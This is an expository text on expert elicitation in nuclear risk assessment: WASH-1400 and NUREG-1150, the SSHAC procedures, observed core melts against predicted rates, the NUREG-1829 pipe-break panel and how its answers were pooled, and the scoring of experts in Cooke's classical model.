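The width of the range determined how much anyone should have learned from the accident. Suppose the factor of five marks the 5% and 95% quantiles of a log-normal distribution. A gamma prior with the same mean and variance is worth 0.62 melts in 7,700 reactor-years, so the team's judgments counted for nearly 40 times as much exposure as the 200 reactor-years on record. Widening the factor to ten, with the same median, cuts this to 0.16 melts in 1,200 reactor-years. One melt in 400 reactor-years then has these effects:

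| Stated range | Mean rate before the accident | Mean rate after it |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 5 | 1 in 12,400 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Factor of 10 | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 1,400 |

The prior means are higher than 1 in 20,000 because that figure is the median of a skewed distribution, whose high values pull the mean above the median. The Lewis group noted that some readers had mistaken the median for a mean, and so thought WASH-1400 predicted fewer melts than it did.

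### NUREG-1150: experts in formal panels

In the 1980s the NRC carried out a new study of five plants, including the two that Rasmussen's team had examined. It published the final version in 1990 as *Severe Accident Risks*, usually known as NUREG-1150. Reviewers of a 1987 draft had objected that a small group of analysts supplied many of the judgments, so the NRC repeated that part of the work with panels of outside specialists. Goossens and Cooke describe the result as the first attempt at a structured procedure for the whole elicitation. The NRC expected to rely on the study's results in its severe accident policy, so in June 1989 it set up a committee of American and foreign specialists to review the study.

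The analysts first chose questions for the panels, limiting them to those that had a large effect on the calculated risk and that neither experiments nor computer models could settle. Most of these questions concerned what happens after a core starts to melt, such as how much hydrogen forms, whether molten fuel breaks through the vessel, and how much pressure the containment can take. The analysts then recruited specialists from national laboratories, universities, consultancies and industry, following the principle in Hora and Iman's paper that a panel should contain a range of opinion.

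At a first meeting, the experts practised stating probabilities and learned about common errors, including overconfidence. Analysts presented the available evidence on each issue and suggested a way to split it into parts. To estimate the jump in pressure when a reactor vessel fails, for example, an expert might consider separately how much molten material comes out, how finely it breaks up and how much hydrogen burns. The experts could use their own breakdown instead. They then had time to study the issues and run calculations before a second meeting, where they presented their analyses to one another.

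The experts did not have to agree. After the discussion, each met privately with a specialist in elicitation and an analyst who knew the subject, which made it harder for a senior colleague to determine the answer. Each expert gave a probability distribution and the reasons for it. The analysts recombined the parts of each expert's answer where necessary and asked the expert to check the result. They then averaged the distributions with equal weights, which keeps disagreement visible. If two experts give narrow ranges that do not overlap, for example, the average has two peaks instead of a single peak at a value neither believes.

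One panel estimated the pressure at which containment buildings would fail. Engineers had designed the containment at Surry, a pressurised-water plant in Virginia, for 45 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. The panel's combined distribution had a mean failure pressure of about 126, nearly three times the design value. Most of the possible pressure spikes in a melt at Surry were above 45 but well below 126. If analysts had assumed that the building would fail at its design pressure, they would have predicted early releases of radioactivity in many accidents that it would probably survive.

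The study's mean estimates for core damage from causes inside the plant ranged from about 1 in 250,000 per reactor-year at Grand Gulf in Mississippi to about 1 in 3,000 at Zion in Illinois. The estimate for Surry was 1 in 25,000. The NRC advised caution about any value below 1 in 100,000, because events the analysts had not considered could matter more than those they had. It reported that experience since WASH-1400 had revealed new ways to rescue a plant during an accident, as well as failures that Rasmussen's team had not fully recognised, including leaking seals on the main coolant pumps.

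Evidence from other fields supports wide ranges for estimates of this kind. Mosleh and Feldman (2016), in *A Meta-Data Informed Comparison of Expert Judgment Reliability*, compared more than 6,600 expert predictions with the values later observed. The experts were wrong by a factor of ten or more in about 8% of their predictions of physical quantities, such as lengths or masses, and in about 20% of their predictions of probabilities and frequencies. For probabilities and frequencies, a range covering 90% of the errors had to extend a factor of 40 in either direction. Only 529 of the predictions were of this second type, and few concerned events as rare as a core melt. For the rarest events in the data, the experts overestimated the rate more often than they underestimated it, so these results do not show that experts generally underestimate remote dangers.

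### SSHAC and the question of whom the experts represent

Giving experts equal weight, as NUREG-1150 did, worked less well for earthquakes. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute, working for the utilities, each used experts to estimate earthquake hazards at nuclear sites in the eastern United States. Their mean hazards for the same sites often differed greatly. In the Livermore study, one expert's model of ground shaking had a large effect on the mean. A very high estimate can dominate an arithmetic average even if almost nobody else in the field believes it.

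The NRC, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz, who had served in the Lewis group. In its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997), the committee attributed much of the disagreement to how the studies had used their experts, and less to the science. It wanted a hazard study to represent the "center, body, and range" of the views the informed technical community would hold if all its members had studied the problem. The centre is the best-supported view, the body is where most of the probability lies, and the range includes less likely views that specialists still consider credible.

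This aim requires experts to play different roles. A proponent argues for a particular model, often one they developed. An evaluator weighs all the models, including rivals to their own, and gives a probability distribution that reflects the evidence for each. Resource experts supply data without taking a position. The same person may be a proponent in one session and an evaluator in the next, but has to know which role applies. Without this distinction, a proponent asked for a distribution may only defend their own model.

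The committee defined four levels of study, so that the effort could match the importance and difficulty of the question:

| Level | Procedure |
|---|---|
| 1 | A technical integrator, who may be one person or a small team, reviews the literature and assigns a distribution. |
| 2 | The integrator also contacts proponents and resource experts to understand their positions. |
| 3 | The integrator also brings them together to debate in workshops. |
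| 4 | A panel of evaluators gives separate distributions after debate, and a facilitator combines them. |

At every level, someone is responsible for the final distribution and has to defend it, so the committee distrusted mechanical weights, including equal ones. Panel members read the same papers and use the same data, so their similar answers are not independent evidence. A panel is also not a random sample of its field. If organisers choose one expert from each of five schools of thought, and only 2% of specialists support one of those schools, equal weights give that school 20%. The committee hoped that full discussion would make equal weights reasonable, but it allowed the facilitator to depart from them where they misrepresented the wider community.

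Goossens and Cooke favour the opposite approach. They cite a review by Clemen and Winkler which found that simple averages tend to do better than both behavioural aggregation and more elaborate formulas, and that a group's best member often outperforms the group. They would question experts separately and weight their answers by performance. They also want everyone with a stake in the decision to accept the combination rule before seeing any answers, so that anyone who rejects it later has to give a reason. SSHAC's facilitator has more room to correct a misleading average, but outsiders have less protection if the facilitator misjudges what the community thinks. Nobody can check that judgement directly, because the community has not carried out the study.

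The NRC's later guidance keeps the four levels. Its 2012 guidelines replaced the views of the informed technical community with "technically defensible interpretations", shifting the focus from how many people hold a view to how well the evidence supports it. The NRC updated the guidelines in 2018 in *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (NUREG-2213). Its staff can use the 2024 guidance by Xing and Morrow for elicitations on other subjects.

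### Predicted and observed core melts

Four more cores melted after Three Mile Island, bringing the total to five. One was at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, where a reactor exploded in 1986. The other three were at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, where an earthquake and tsunami cut off power in March 2011. By then the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At WASH-1400's central rate of 1 in 20,000, the expected number of melts was 0.7, and the chance of five or more was about 1 in 1,100. At the top of its range, 1 in 4,000, the expected number was 3.6, and the chance of five or more was 30%. The record is therefore strongly inconsistent with the central figure, if that figure is applied to all reactors, but consistent with the upper end.

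Rasmussen's team did not claim to describe all reactors. Its figure was for US water-cooled plants of the early 1970s, and the Chernobyl reactor was of a very different design, without a containment building of the Western kind. Published estimates of the observed rate depend on such choices. Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012), in *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents*, counted Chernobyl and the three Fukushima reactors but left out Three Mile Island, whose containment had held. Four melts in 14,500 reactor-years is 1 in about 3,600, which they rounded down to 1 in 5,000. Other defensible counts give different rates:

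| What counts as an event | Events to 2011 | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melted cores at the three best-known sites | 5 | 14,500 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Melted cores with a major release | 4 | 14,500 | 1 in 3,600 |
| Accidents, with Fukushima counted once | 3 | 14,500 | 1 in 4,800 |
| The five cores plus four earlier partial melts | 9 | 14,500 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Melted cores at US commercial plants since Fermi 1 | 1 | About 3,600 | 1 in 3,600 |

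The four earlier partial melts occurred at Fermi 1, at Lucens in Switzerland, and twice at Saint-Laurent in France. They involved small or unusual reactors and much less fuel, so including them suits an estimate of the risk from nuclear power in general better than one for large modern plants.

Counting Fukushima once is reasonable for a statistical test, because the three melts shared a cause and the Poisson formula assumes independent events. On that count, the chance of at least three accidents at WASH-1400's central rate was about 4%, which is much weaker evidence against that rate than 1 in 1,100. But an estimate of how many reactors will melt should count all three. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014), in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, rejected the assumption of independence and gave recent years more weight. They found that Fukushima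 raised the estimated probability of a melt in the following year tenfold.

Defenders of the low predictions argue that engineers have corrected the causes of past accidents, so the historical average overstates today's risk. This is partly true. US plants have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another melt, although that record rules out only rates above about one melt per 1,300 reactor-years. But almost any accident looks exceptional once investigators have explained it. Fukushima also began with a type of event that risk analysts had often treated as minor. The 1975 NRC report called the risk from tidal waves at coastal plants negligible, and the NUREG-1150 figures quoted above exclude earthquakes and floods.

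By 2011 the operating record was long enough to outweigh much of the original disagreement about the prior. Updating the factor-of-five version of WASH-1400's estimate on five melts gives 1 in 4,000, and the factor-of-ten version gives 1 in 3,000. Counting Fukushima's three melts as one changes these results to 1 in 6,100 and 1 in 5,000. The choice of what to count therefore affects the estimate more than how much one trusts Rasmussen's team.

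## Large pipe breaks in reactors: twelve experts and a rule of combination

No medium-sized or large pipe in the main cooling circuit of a commercial reactor had ever broken, so analysts estimating the rate of such breaks had no events to count, whereas those estimating the rate of core melts had five by 2011. US regulations still required every plant's emergency cooling system to cope with the sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in that circuit, which is about 30 inches in diameter at most pressurised-water reactors. Engineers widely regarded such a break as extremely unlikely, and the NRC thought plants might be safer if they put the effort into preparing for more probable accidents. It proposed a new rule, 10 CFR 50.46a, that would allow plants to use a smaller break as the basis for design.

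To choose the smaller size, NRC staff needed to know how the rate of breaks falls as break size increases. They asked twelve experts and published the results in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008), usually known as NUREG-1829.

### From small leaks to large breaks

Earlier studies had estimated the rate of large breaks by extrapolating from other failures. Rasmussen's team took its pipe-break rates mainly from oil and gas pipelines, which gave one large break in about 3,300 reactor-years. A 1999 study for the NRC instead counted leaks in reactor pipes and multiplied the leak rate by the probability that a leaking pipe would go on to break:

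probability of a break, given a leak = 2.5 / D,

where D is the pipe's diameter in millimetres. The probability is 5% for a 50 mm pipe and 1% for a 250 mm pipe. For a 750 mm pipe the formula gives 0.33%, but the study kept 1% for everything above 250 mm, to be cautious. Its large-break rate for pressurised-water reactors was about 1 in 280,000 reactor-years, roughly 80 times lower than Rasmussen's.

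The formula came from work on cracks caused by metal fatigue, and other kinds of damage need not follow it. Some pipes also break without leaking first. Hydrogen explosions burst pipes at the Hamaoka plant in Japan and the Brunsbüttel plant in Germany, and in 1986 an 18-inch pipe outside the main cooling circuit at Surry ruptured because of corrosion. Past leaks may also be a poor guide to future ones. In the early 1980s, a form of stress corrosion cracking raised the rate of crack discoveries in boiling-water reactors about tenfold for some four years, until repairs and changes in water chemistry brought it down. By 2003 a related form of cracking had appeared in pressurised-water reactors, too late to affect the 1999 figures.

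The main alternative was probabilistic fracture mechanics, in which a computer simulates the growth of cracks under randomly chosen stresses and flaws. These models can represent a new kind of damage before it has caused many leaks, but their results depend heavily on their assumptions. In one comparison, the NRC staff changed only the assumption about how a cracked pipe fails, and the calculated probability of failure changed by up to five orders of magnitude.

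### The pilot, the panel and the training

The staff first tried an elicitation on their own colleagues, using a questionnaire that asked how the rate for each part of a reactor compared with those in the 1999 study. The colleagues answered without an interviewer and misunderstood some of the questions. The 1999 rates also covered too many different conditions to be good starting points, and many people found it too hard to make a single forecast for the next 35 years. For the formal study, the staff therefore interviewed each expert, defined narrower starting points, and asked separately about plants at 25, 40 and 60 years of age. The 25-year figures represented the present, since US reactors were about 25 years old on average.

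The staff collected 55 names for the formal panel, approached 25 people and chose 12, all with at least 25 years' experience. Two came from European regulatory bodies, three from reactor vendors and owners' groups, and four worked mainly as NRC consultants. The other three had done research for the industry.

At the first meeting, in February 2003, the experts practised by estimating how many men aged 65 or over lived in the United States, how many per 1,000 had each of six chronic conditions, and how the rates of those conditions compared between age groups. They gave a middle value and a 90% range for each quantity. Some of the staff running the elicitation also took part.

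| Question | Ranges containing the true answer |
|---|---|
| Number of men aged 65 or over | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Rates of six conditions | 55 of 90 (61%) |
| Ratios, ages 45–64 to 65 and over | 69 of 96 (72%) |
| Ratios, under 45 to ages 45–64 | 68 of 96 (71%) |

Overall, 69% of the ranges contained the truth instead of 90%, so the group was overconfident. The staff also took the results as support for a principle behind their main questionnaire, that people judge ratios better than absolute rates. This support is modest because the ratio questions came last and concerned the same six conditions, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The exercise tested habits of judgment rather than knowledge of pipes, and the staff did not use it to weight some experts more than others.

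### Base cases and ratios

A metallurgist may know that one pipe cracks more readily than another but have no feel for a rate of one in 100 million years. The staff therefore gave the panel calculated break rates for precisely defined situations, called base cases, and asked how other parts of the plant compared. One of the five base cases for pipes was cracking in the hot leg, the large pipe that carries heated water away from a pressurised-water reactor.

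Four panel members calculated the base-case rates separately. William Galyean, who had co-written the 1999 study, started from the fact that US reactors had run for 2,647 reactor-years without a pipe break that lost more than 100 gallons a minute. He used a prior intended to be uninformative, worth half an event and no exposure, so his estimate was

0.5 / 2,647 = 0.00019, or about 1 in 5,300 reactor-years.

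He divided this rate among the plant's systems in proportion to their recorded cracks and leaks, then extended it to larger breaks. The study used six size categories, from a hole half an inch across to a complete break of the largest pipe. Galyean assumed that the rate fell by half an order of magnitude, a factor of about 3.2, from each category to the next, or by a factor of 316 from the smallest to the largest. His rates for the larger sizes came from this assumption rather than from observed breaks.

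Bengt Lydell also used operating experience, but built up his estimates from the cracking of individual welds. For the smallest breaks, his results were always within a factor of ten of Galyean's. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Lydell's database included all the events in Galyean's, and his rates also fell by about half an order of magnitude per category.

The other two, David Harris and Vic Chapman, used fracture mechanics, and their results differed by seven orders of magnitude for one nozzle. Harris assumed that a sleeve protecting the nozzle from sudden temperature changes had failed, as it typically has when such nozzles crack in service. Chapman assumed it was intact. When Harris repeated his calculation with an intact sleeve, the results still differed by three orders of magnitude. Chapman also calculated a rate of less than one in ten billion years for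 even small breaks in the hot leg, mainly because he left out stress corrosion.

The NRC staff argued that a probability is not wrong just because it is tiny. Someone who buys one ticket in each of three lotteries, with a one in a million chance each time, has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of winning all three. That calculation is reliable because the odds are known and the draws are independent, but an analyst studying pipes may have missed a kind of damage, which would make the result wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

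People who start from a given number tend not to adjust it far enough, a bias called anchoring. The staff warned the panel about this bias during the training but still supplied base cases to start from, because they judged that experts would do worse without them. Panel members could pick any of the base cases, modify them or ignore them, and many chose the ones derived from operating experience. If those base cases understated the rate of large breaks, many of the experts would have started too low, and no one could have detected the error from the range of their answers or from the way the staff combined them.

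For each important system, an expert compared its contribution with that of a base case for each size of break. In the staff's example, an imaginary expert compares the system that removes heat after shutdown with the hot leg, and gives ratios of 100, 50, 20, 10, 5 and 0 from the smallest category to the largest. The heat-removal system has many more small cracks than the hot leg, so it is much more likely to cause a small break, but none of its pipes is big enough to cause the largest. If the hot leg's base-case rate for the third category were 1 in 10 million, the ratio of 20 would imply a rate of 1 in 500,000 for the heat-removal system.

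The experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every ratio and explained their reasons. They could also work in more detail, comparing particular combinations of metal, load and damage. The staff fitted log-normal distributions to the quantiles, multiplied the ratios by the base-case rates, and added up the contributions to get each expert's total for each size of break.

### The interviews and the chance to revise

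The experts had one to four months to prepare their answers. Each then spent a day with a team that included specialists in reactor components, a specialist in elicitation and two note-takers. The team compared the expert's numbers with the reasons given for them and quite often found that they did not match, for instance because the expert had misread a question or given a ratio that contradicted an opinion expressed elsewhere. The experts then had another one to four months to correct and complete their answers.

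At a later group meeting, the staff presented the preliminary results and the reasons behind them, including those for unusually high or low estimates. The experts could revise their answers again, but most left them unchanged. If an expert had given an answer without a range, the staff added one that matched the expert's other ranges and asked the expert to approve it. The staff did not supply answers where experts had declined to answer outside their field. Several experts answered for only one type of reactor, so each set of results represents fewer than twelve opinions.

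No two experts used exactly the same method, and a few gave absolute rates instead of ratios. This variety offers some protection against a shared mistake, but the protection is limited because the panel had seen the same base cases, failure records and presentations.

### The estimates

The table gives the panel's estimates of break frequency per calendar year for pressurised-water reactors in the mid-2000s. Each row covers all breaks of at least the stated size.

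| Width of opening | 5% quantile | Median | Mean | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ inch | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 7.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.3 × 10⁻² |
| 1⅝ inches | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻³ |
| 3 inches | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 inches | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 14 inches | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
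| 31 inches | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

For the largest break, the median is about one in 830 million years and the mean about one in 34 million, 24 times as high. They differ so much because the distribution is extremely wide and skewed. For a log-normal distribution,

mean / median = e^(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the rate. The 95% quantile is 68 times the median, which makes σ about 2.6 and the ratio about 27, close to the actual 24. A panel that believed this distribution would think it almost 90% likely that the true rate was below the mean. For half-inch breaks the 95% quantile is only six times the median, and the mean is less than twice the median.

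A regulator who wants the expected number of breaks needs the mean. For the largest break, the mean depends mostly on how much probability the experts gave to rates they thought unlikely, which the median doesn't show.

The experts also disagreed more as the breaks got larger. The staff put 95% confidence bounds around each combined estimate to show the disagreement, and the widest bounds spanned three orders of magnitude. Bounds around an average are usually narrower than the spread of the individual answers, so the experts' own estimates probably differed even more. They agreed much more about causes. Most thought welds were the most likely places to fail, and that a small pipe was more likely to break completely than a large pipe was to develop a hole of the same size.

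The estimates do not cover every cause of a break. The staff told the panel to assume that plants followed the regulations and kept operating much as before. The panel also left out earthquakes, falling crane loads and severe water hammer, a violent pressure surge in a pipe. An earthquake could break a main pipe indirectly, for example by bringing down a steam generator's supports. Studies in the 1980s had put the median rate of such indirect breaks at Westinghouse's pressurised-water reactors between 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Even the lower figure exceeds the panel's mean for the largest break. The NRC studied earthquakes separately. The panel's figure is therefore not the total rate of such breaks, because it leaves out what may be the main cause.

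### Widening the narrowest ranges

The staff expected the experts to be overconfident about pipes too. They considered widening everyone's ranges, but found that this could cause "large, unsupportable increases" in the means and 95% quantiles.

If the experts' 90% ranges for pipes were really 70% ranges, as in the training exercise, a rough correction would make each range about 1.6 times as wide on a logarithmic scale. For the largest break in a pressurised-water reactor, the 95% quantile would rise from 68 times the median to about 800 times. The mean would increase more than thirtyfold, even after cutting off the top 0.1% of the distribution, as the staff did when calculating means.

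The staff instead widened only the ranges of experts who had given relatively narrow ones, which modestly raised the combined means and 95% quantiles. This correction is reasonable when an expert is much more certain than colleagues with the same evidence, although that expert may know more. But it compares the experts only with one another, so it cannot correct overconfidence that the whole panel shares. The training exercise suggested that the experts did share some, and nobody tested whether they were equally overconfident about pipes.

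### Three ways to combine the same answers

The staff tested how much the results depended on their choices, including the shape of the distributions, the correction for overconfidence and the assumed correlation between an expert's answers. The pooling rule made the most difference. For the published table, the staff took the geometric mean of the experts' medians, and they did the same for the means and the other quantiles.

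A simplified panel shows the effect of other combination rules. Suppose four experts give medians of 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ a year for the same break. Each expert's distribution is log-normal, with 5% and 95% quantiles a factor of ten below and above that expert's median.

| Pooling rule | 5% quantile | Median | Mean | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of each figure | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
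| Arithmetic mean of each figure | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mixture of the distributions | 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

A mixture gives each expert a one in four chance of being right and averages their whole distributions. Its mean is the same as under the arithmetic rule and nearly nine times the mean under the geometric rule. The expert with the highest estimate accounts for 90% of that mean, the weakness SSHAC had criticised in earthquake studies.

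The geometric rule has a different weakness, which is that its combined range does not reflect how much the experts disagree. In this example, the experts' medians differ by a factor of 1,000, but the rule's 5% and 95% quantiles are a factor of 100 apart, the same as for each expert alone. In the mixture, those quantiles are a factor of about 11,000 apart. The quantiles in the NRC table likewise describe how uncertain the experts were individually, and a reader has to look at the separate confidence bounds to see how much they disagreed.

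The geometric means for different kinds of break also may not sum to the geometric mean for the total. If one expert gives rates of 1 and 9 for two kinds of break and another gives 9 and 1, both expect a total of 10, but the geometric means for the two kinds are 3 and 3, which sum to 6. Something similar seems to have happened in the study. For the smallest breaks in pressurised-water reactors, the combined means were 3.7 per 1,000 years for ruptured steam generator tubes and 1.9 for everything else, which sum to 5.6, but the combined mean for the total was 7.3.

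The staff preferred geometric means because the results lay close to the middle of the panel's answers and were not dominated by any expert's extreme answer. The results also agreed fairly well with operating experience and earlier studies. These are good reasons if the aim is to report what a typical panel member thought. A decision-maker who thinks any of the experts might be right has more reason to use the mixture, because it allows for the most worried expert being correct. Agreement with earlier studies is weak support for the large-break figures, since those studies had extrapolated from smaller failures too.

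Two outside reviewers examined the calculations. Corwin Atwood, a statistician and another co-author of the 1999 study, found errors in the analysis and gave an exact formula for means the staff had approximated. Alan Brothers, a decision analyst, considered the elicitation process sound, though it was not the focus of his review. The reviewers' recommendations focused on how the staff had combined the estimates, and the leading alternative was a mixture. The staff corrected the errors and calculated the mixture, but published it as a sensitivity test and kept geometric means for the main table. They reported that for this panel both the mixture and arithmetic means could give significantly higher means and 95% quantiles.

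The NRC did not recommend one set of figures for every purpose. In *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies for the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*, Eide, Rasmuson and Atwood (2008) chose the geometric means for the NRC's models for assessing individual plants, because those models are meant to use central estimates. For the proposed rule on pipe breaks, the NRC staff considered the results of all the sensitivity tests.

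The pooling rule could have changed the break size chosen for such a regulation. Suppose a regulator wanted plants to be designed for every break with a rate above 1 in 100,000 a year. Eide and colleagues estimate rates between the published sizes by drawing straight lines on logarithmic scales. With this method, the published means for pressurised-water reactors fall below the threshold at an opening of about 3.6 inches. If another pooling rule made every mean nine times higher, as in the example with four experts, the size would be about 8 inches. Both sizes are far smaller than the largest pipe, so the panel's figures would support relaxing the old requirement with either pooling rule, at least for the causes the panel considered.

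### The check against small breaks

Only the smallest category had enough events to compare with the estimates. The NRC staff compared the panel's means with rates calculated from reported events up to the end of 2006, per calendar year:

| Breaks of at least ½ inch | Panel's mean | From reported events |
|---|---|---|
| Boiling-water reactors | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pressurised-water reactors, total | 7.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.6 × 10⁻³ |
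| – steam generator tubes | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 3.2 × 10⁻³ |
| – everything else | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The panel's mean was less than 20% above the observed rate for boiling-water reactors and twice the observed rate for pressurised-water reactors. Nearly half of the excess for pressurised-water reactors is the gap, noted above, between the panel's total and the sum of its two parts. Most of the rest came from the estimate for parts other than steam generator tubes, which was nearly five times the observed rate. The experts did not think the past was a fair guide, because they expected the new form of stress corrosion to cause more failures until operators learned to control it.

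Even this comparison rests on very few events. Eide and colleagues discuss a 1991 leak at a pressurised-water reactor that averaged about 80 gallons a minute, below the small-break threshold of 100, but briefly reached about 130. NUREG-1829 counted it as a small break, while the NRC's database of operating events did not. Based on operating experience from 1988 to 2007 and a prior worth half an event, including the leak roughly triples the estimated rate, from 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻³ per year of operation.

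The check also provides little evidence about the estimates for large breaks. The experts already knew about the small failures, and many had started from base cases derived from them, so reasonable agreement was likely. They then had to lower the mean for pressurised-water reactors by a factor of about 250,000 to get from small breaks to the largest. An expert could have estimated the rate of small breaks perfectly and still misjudged the drop to the largest by a factor of 1,000.

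Later experience can correct the small-break estimates fairly quickly. Eide and colleagues turned the panel's estimate for small breaks in pressurised-water reactors, excluding steam generator tubes, into a gamma prior worth 0.38 breaks in 195 years of operation. US pressurised-water reactors then ran for 252 years of operation between 2004 and 2007 without a small break. Updating on that record gives

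0.382 / (195.2 + 252.1) = 0.00085,

which lowers the estimate from 1 in 510 to 1 in 1,170. If the experts had overestimated the effect of the new cracking, four years of operation would already have corrected much of the error.

The prior for breaks wider than six inches carried the same weight as observing 0.295 breaks in 109,100 years of reactor operation. Data from the same four years would have lowered that estimate by about 0.2%, and Eide and colleagues left it unchanged. The whole US record was not much more informative. Even if the true rate had been 100 times the panel's mean, there would have been about an even chance of seeing no break of that size in the 2,647 reactor-years to April 2003.

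## Cooke's classical model: weighting experts by their answers to questions with known answers

The pipe-break panel's answers to the NRC staff's practice questions on the health of older Americans showed that the panel was overconfident, but the staff still weighted every expert equally. In the classical model, such a test determines each expert's weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the method in the late 1980s. Experts answer seed questions with known answers alongside the target questions, whose answers nobody knows. Those who do better on the seed questions get more weight on the target questions. The model is named after classical hypothesis testing because it treats each expert's probabilities as a hypothesis and measures how well the known answers support it.

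### Finding seed questions

The seed questions must come from the experts' own field. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, cite research showing that people's performance on general-knowledge questions does not predict their performance in their own field. The experts must also be unable to look up or remember the answers.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer seed questions that ask for predictions about the same subject as the target questions. An analyst who wants to know how many European children will be unvaccinated in 2030 could ask experts in November to predict figures that the World Health Organization will publish in December. If no such data are due, the analyst can use unpublished past data on the same subject or predictions in a neighbouring one. Past data from a neighbouring subject are the last resort.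 One panel had to judge what a parasite would do to an oyster species it had only recently infected. The panel's seed questions concerned the same parasite in a different oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster.

Hanea and Nane also want seeds to have the same format as the target questions, since skill at one kind of judgment may not carry over to another. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seeds, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target questions.

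Seed questions can be poor tests of expertise even when they come from the right field. Experts on one panel had to forecast the amount of space debris over the next ten years, and their seed questions were about how many tracked particles had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts did not know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens concluded that the seed questions had not drawn on any knowledge the experts had.

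### The calibration score

Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every seed. These divide the possible answers into four bins: below the 5% quantile, from there to the median, from the median to the 95% quantile, and above it. If the expert's quantiles are accurate, the true answers fall into the bins with probabilities

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

Let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of the true answers that actually fell into each bin. The relative entropy of s with respect to p measures how far apart the two are:

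I(s | p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

It is zero when they match and grows as they diverge. If there are N seeds and the expert's quantiles are accurate, 2N × I(s | p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such a variable would be at least as large as the value the expert obtained:

Cal = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I(s | p)).

A score near zero means that accurate quantiles would very rarely have produced such a poor match.

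Suppose ten seed questions ask for percentages, and the true answers are 22, 34, 42, 46, 48, 51, 54, 57, 63 and 78. Three experts answer 50 as the median every time and differ only in how wide they make their ranges. Expert A always gives 30 and 70 as the outer quantiles. One truth is below 30, four lie between 30 and 50, four between 50 and 70, and one above 70, so

I = 2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.0444,

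2N × I = 20 × 0.0444 = 0.89,

and the calibration score is 0.83. The same calculation for all three experts gives:

| Expert | 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles | Truths in each bin | 2N × I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 50, 70 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| B | 40, 50, 60 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| C | 45, 50, 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.0018 |

Expert A's score is the highest possible with ten seed questions. A score of 1 requires a perfect match, and with ten questions that would mean half a true value in each outer bin. No expert can therefore score 1 with fewer than 20 questions.

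Four of the ten true values fell outside B's 90% ranges, when only one would be expected to. If they had really been 90% ranges, the chance of four or more misses would have been only 1.3%. B's calibration score was still above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis, because the score also tests how the true values divide around the median, where B did well.

### The information score

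An expert could almost always capture the truth by giving enormous ranges. The information score therefore measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a flat background. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's 5% and 95% quantiles, as well as the true answer if it is known, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. For percentages, the analyst can simply use 0 to 100. The expert's probability is spread evenly within each bin. If bin i takes up a share rᵢ of the whole interval, the expert's score on that question is

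Inf = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ),

and the analyst averages this over the questions. An expert who gave 5, 50 and 95 on a scale from 0 to 100 would score zero. A's bins take up 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the scale, so

Inf = 0.1 ln(0.05/0.3) + 0.9 ln(0.45/0.2) = 0.55.

B scores 1.15 and C scores 1.76, so halving the width of a range adds about 0.6. When the answers span more than about four orders of magnitude, as estimates of rare failure rates often do, the analyst measures the bins on a logarithmic scale.

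### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, unless the calibration score is below a cut-off α:

w = Cal × Inf if Cal ≥ α, and w = 0 otherwise.

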